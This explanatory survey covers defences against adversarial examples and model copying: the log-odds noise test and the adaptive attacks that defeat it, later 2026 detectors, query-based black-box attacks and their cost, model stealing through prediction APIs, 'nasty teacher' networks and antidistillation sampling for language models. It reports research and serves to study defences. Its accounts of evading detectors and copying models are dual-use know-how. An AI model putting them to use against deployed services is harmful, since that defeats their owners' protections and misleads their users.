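When an attack makes a network label a photo of a car "cat", the score for "car" becomes one of the wrong-class scores. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed adding random noise to the image to find the true class. They argued that an attack's changes are finely tuned to one image, so noise partly undoes them and pushes the scores back towards the true class. Noise usually doesn't push the scores of an ordinary photo towards any particular class.

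Let y be the predicted class and i any other class. The log-odds between them are dᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) − z_y(x), which is negative because y has the highest logit. The test has four steps:

1. Add random noise η to the input many times and average the shift in the log-odds, gᵢ = E[dᵢ(x + η) − dᵢ(x)].
2. Standardise the shift as ḡᵢ = (gᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation for clean images of class y.
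3. Flag the image if ḡᵢ reaches a threshold τᵢ for any class i. The thresholds limit false alarms to about 1% of clean images.
4. For a flagged image, guess that the original class is the one with the largest ḡᵢ − τᵢ.

Suppose an altered photo of a car gets logits of 9 for cat, 6 for car and 3 for bicycle, and noise changes them on average to 8, 7 and 3. The log-odds relative to cat rise by 2 for car and by 1 for bicycle. If both rise by an average of 0.5 on clean photos of cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised shifts are 3 and 1. With a threshold of 2, the test flags the image and gives "car" as the likely true class.

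The network still predicts "cat" after the noise, so checking the label alone would not have detected the attack. Roth and colleagues found the same on real images, where noise raised the true class's probability faster than any other class's but didn't generally make it the highest. Their adversarial examples were also slightly further from the nearest decision boundary than ordinary photos were, so the test isn't just picking out borderline images.

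On CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of adversarial examples for a WideResNet and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean images. On five ImageNet networks, it detected 99.6% to 99.9% of adversarial examples. With a small extra classifier trained on the shifts, the WideResNet classified 92.7% of attacked images correctly, compared with 55.2% for an adversarially trained version of the same network.

Roth and colleagues also tried an attack designed with the test in mind. Detection fell to 71.4%, and accuracy on attacked images fell to 56.0%, almost the same as with adversarial training. The test's large advantage had therefore depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

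### Attacks aimed at the detector

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) showed in *Are Odds Really Odd?* that even the 71.4% was too optimistic, by developing a stronger attack on the test. They then tried to repair the defence by replacing the fixed thresholds with a small neural network that takes the same logits as input, and trained later versions of it on the attacks that had beaten earlier ones. The table shows the percentage of adversarial CIFAR-10 images detected, with false alarms on 5% of clean images.

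| Detector | Earlier attack | Attack aimed at this detector |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | 99.9 | 2.2 |
| Small network | 100 | 1.6 |
| Small network, trained on the attack that beat it | 62.7 | 1.7 |
| Small network, retrained over 25 rounds | 83.1 | 2.9 |

Every figure in the last column is below 5%, so the detectors flagged these altered images less often than ordinary photos.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested the log-odds defence using its published code. They reduced detection to 0% while fooling the classifier every time, under the same limit on the size of the change as in the 71.4% result. In their view, the defence rests on the common mistake of assuming that all adversarial examples share the peculiarities of standard attacks.

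Hosseini and colleagues tested only one network on one dataset, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that logit statistics can't be used to detect adversarial examples at all. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether the test would work better on an adversarially trained network.

### Detectors from 2026

Like the log-odds test, other detectors have proved weak. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner had already evaded ten earlier detectors. Recent detectors that rely on a fixed score have done little better.

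*TriScore* (2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar inputs and reports that it isn't robust to attackers who know about it. An ordinary attack got 77% of inputs both misclassified and past the detector on a ResNet-50, but only 16% on Swin-T, a transformer. An attack aimed at the detector raised these figures to 96% and 99%, respectively.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested detectors that measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of normal images. One seemed to catch every attack, but it also rejected 77% of new clean images. None of the detectors resisted an attacker who could target them.

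Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, had more success with a second network. They trained this network to recover the true class from attacked images, including images crafted to fool this network itself. Their detector rejects an input if the second network gives too little probability to the class that the first one predicted. The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial examples that got past each detector, with false alarms on about 5% of clean images. Each attack targeted the detector it was tested against.

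| Dataset | Top probability, limit per pixel | Second network, limit per pixel | Second network, limit on total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 57.2 | 95.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.2 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 (larger photos) | 99.9 | 51.3 | 37.6 |

This is a real improvement, though more than half of the attacks still got through under the limit the network had trained on. Nearly all of the benefit came from training on attacks, since without it 99.8% of them got past the detector on CIFAR-10. The method therefore works for much the same reason as adversarial training, and it similarly lowers accuracy on clean images. The second network scored 85.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images, against 93.4% for the first.

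The size of the changes probably explains much of why the last column looks erratic. The limit on total change was 3.0 for every dataset. Under the per-pixel limit, the total can't exceed about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, but it can reach 5.2 for an STL-10 photo of the usual 96 × 96 pixels. The second attack was therefore allowed larger total changes than the per-pixel limit permits on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but smaller ones on STL-10.

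Testing many inputs together gives better results. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the penultimate-layer features of a batch of inputs with those of known clean images. When every image in the batch was adversarial, it detected 81.8% of batches of 10 and 99.8% of batches of 20 against an attack designed to evade it. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, it detected only 35% of batches, even against an ordinary attack. The method could help a service notice many altered images arriving together, but it offers little protection against a single one.

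### How many queries does withholding the scores cost an attacker?

An attacker who can only send inputs to a service can't compute gradients, but can estimate them from how the scores respond to small changes. Withholding scores makes this harder. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on an Inception-V3 network with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each attack had to make the network output a randomly chosen class and could change each colour value by at most 5% of its range. The last column applies a price the paper quotes for one commercial service, $2.40 per 1,000 queries.

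| What the service returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

With every score hidden except the highest, the attack needed about four times as many queries as it did with all the scores visible. With that score hidden too, it needed about 230 times as many, but the success rate hardly fell. The test with no scores used 100 images, and the others used 1,000. The group also fooled Google's commercial image classifier, which returned scores for at most ten classes.

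Withholding the scores doesn't change the classifier or its adversarial examples, so attacks that use only labels still work. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that these attacks are slow because they have to search close to the decision boundary, where the label changes. According to Tramèr and colleagues, they can do as well as gradient-based attacks if they run for long enough.

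These attacks have also become faster. The attack in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) starts from an image of the target class and moves it towards the original photo. It needed 251 queries on average to close 60% of the distance, compared with 845 for the next best method. With 40% of the distance remaining, the image may still be visibly altered, so these figures aren't comparable with the 2.7 million above. But they suggest that a limit of a few thousand queries protects less than it did in 2018.

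Rounding the scores falls between showing and hiding them. Tramèr and colleagues note that very fine rounding doesn't stop an attacker from estimating how the scores respond to changes in the input. Rounding to three decimals hides much more. A target class with a probability of one in a million would show as 0.000 until that probability had risen 500-fold, which leaves the attacker with little more than the top few scores. By the figures above, that might make an attack take several times as much work.

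A service can also try to detect an attacker's search for an adversarial image, since the attacker has to send many similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that tracks the soft labels across successive queries. When its developers tried to evade it, their attack succeeded only by adding a large amount of noise. They argue that any other attack would need a similar amount, but they haven't shown this. The detector also can't detect a search run on a surrogate network elsewhere.

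Withholding the scores also means that honest users can't tell a confident prediction from a guess, see the second choice, or run their own check for unfamiliar inputs. But with language models, hiding token probabilities has the further benefit of making it harder to recover someone's prompt.

### Copying a model from its scores

Scores also make a model easier to copy. As in Ojha and colleagues' two-class example, someone could work out a linear spam filter with 100 features from its scores on 101 suitably varied emails. If the filter returned only the predicted class, each email would reveal at most one bit.

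Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used confidence scores to make near-perfect copies of several kinds of model, including logistic regressions, neural networks and decision trees. Their attacks worked against the online services of BigML and Amazon. They found that potentially harmful copying was still possible when the scores were withheld.

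### Nasty teachers

Instead of hiding the scores, an owner can make them misleading. *Undistillable* (2021) introduced the "nasty teacher", a network that predicts the right class but gives wrong-class scores that are bad for students. Its training loss has two parts:

L = cross-entropy with the hard labels − ω × KL divergence from a reference network's output

The first part keeps the predictions accurate. The second rewards the network for differing from the reference network, and ω sets the balance between the two parts. Since the top class has to stay correct, most of the difference is in the probabilities of the wrong classes. A nasty teacher might label the car seen from the front correctly but give its second-highest score to "frog", although nothing in the picture looks like one.

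A nasty teacher's scores should harm a student more than randomly shuffled scores do, because its errors are consistent enough for the student to learn them.

A nasty teacher gives only limited protection. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) presents methods that improve what students learn from one by up to 68.63%. A copier can also ignore the scores and train on the predicted classes, which are still correct. Honest users who rely only on the top class lose almost nothing, but those who also read the runner-up get false information about the image. That may be worse than getting no scores, because these users have no warning that the information is false.

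*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Making Qwen3-8B "undistillable" changed each of the seven scores reported for the model itself by at most 0.03.

### Antidistillation sampling

Most people who copy a language model train on the text it writes, especially its reasoning traces, the working it produces before an answer. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, tried to make that text harmful to a student by changing the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token:

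1. Choose a small "proxy" model to stand in for the unknown student, and compute the gradient g of its loss on the task to protect. Moving the proxy's weights θ along g makes it worse at the task.
2. At each position in the text, measure how much a small move along g would raise the log-probability of each possible token, Δ = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)]/ε.
3. Sample the next token with probability proportional to exp(log p_teacher/τ + λΔ), where τ is the sampling temperature and λ the strength of the defence.

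Training a student on a token moves its weights in the direction that makes the token more probable. If Δ is positive, that direction overlaps with g, so learning the token makes the proxy worse at the task. (Overlapping gradients also explain how a student learns digits from noise.) Two runs of the proxy are enough to compute Δ for the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "thus" 0.4, with τ = 1. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "thus", the adjusted probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. The teacher now usually writes "thus", which was already a plausible choice.

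In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter teacher solved school mathematics problems, and the student came from a different model family than the proxy. The defence could make the student less accurate than it was before distillation while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. Raising the sampling temperature had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

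Honest users also get worse answers, as the published examples show. When the teacher's accuracy was 82.0%, its solution to a problem about saving for a wallet was clear, apart from an arithmetic slip and an odd reference to "Stingy Betty". At 70.8%, it began another answer with a string of unrelated words and said it wasn't designed to help with sales calculations, then solved the problem correctly. At 28.4%, much of its reasoning was gibberish.

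Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, put the trade-off at roughly a 40% loss of accuracy for the student and 20% for the teacher. They also showed that the result depends on what the copier is assumed to do. Cleaning up the collected text, with no extra queries, made the student significantly more accurate than in the original evaluation. They note that many providers have restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk of copying.

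The defence appears even weaker when the copier keeps training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed a small student at first. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the students from the two weaker settings performed almost as well as a student of the undefended teacher. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it also made the teacher nearly useless.

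Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. Their student models had at most 3 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. But the difficulty they describe doesn't depend on size, because a mathematician and someone copying the model can both ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps makes it less useful to both.
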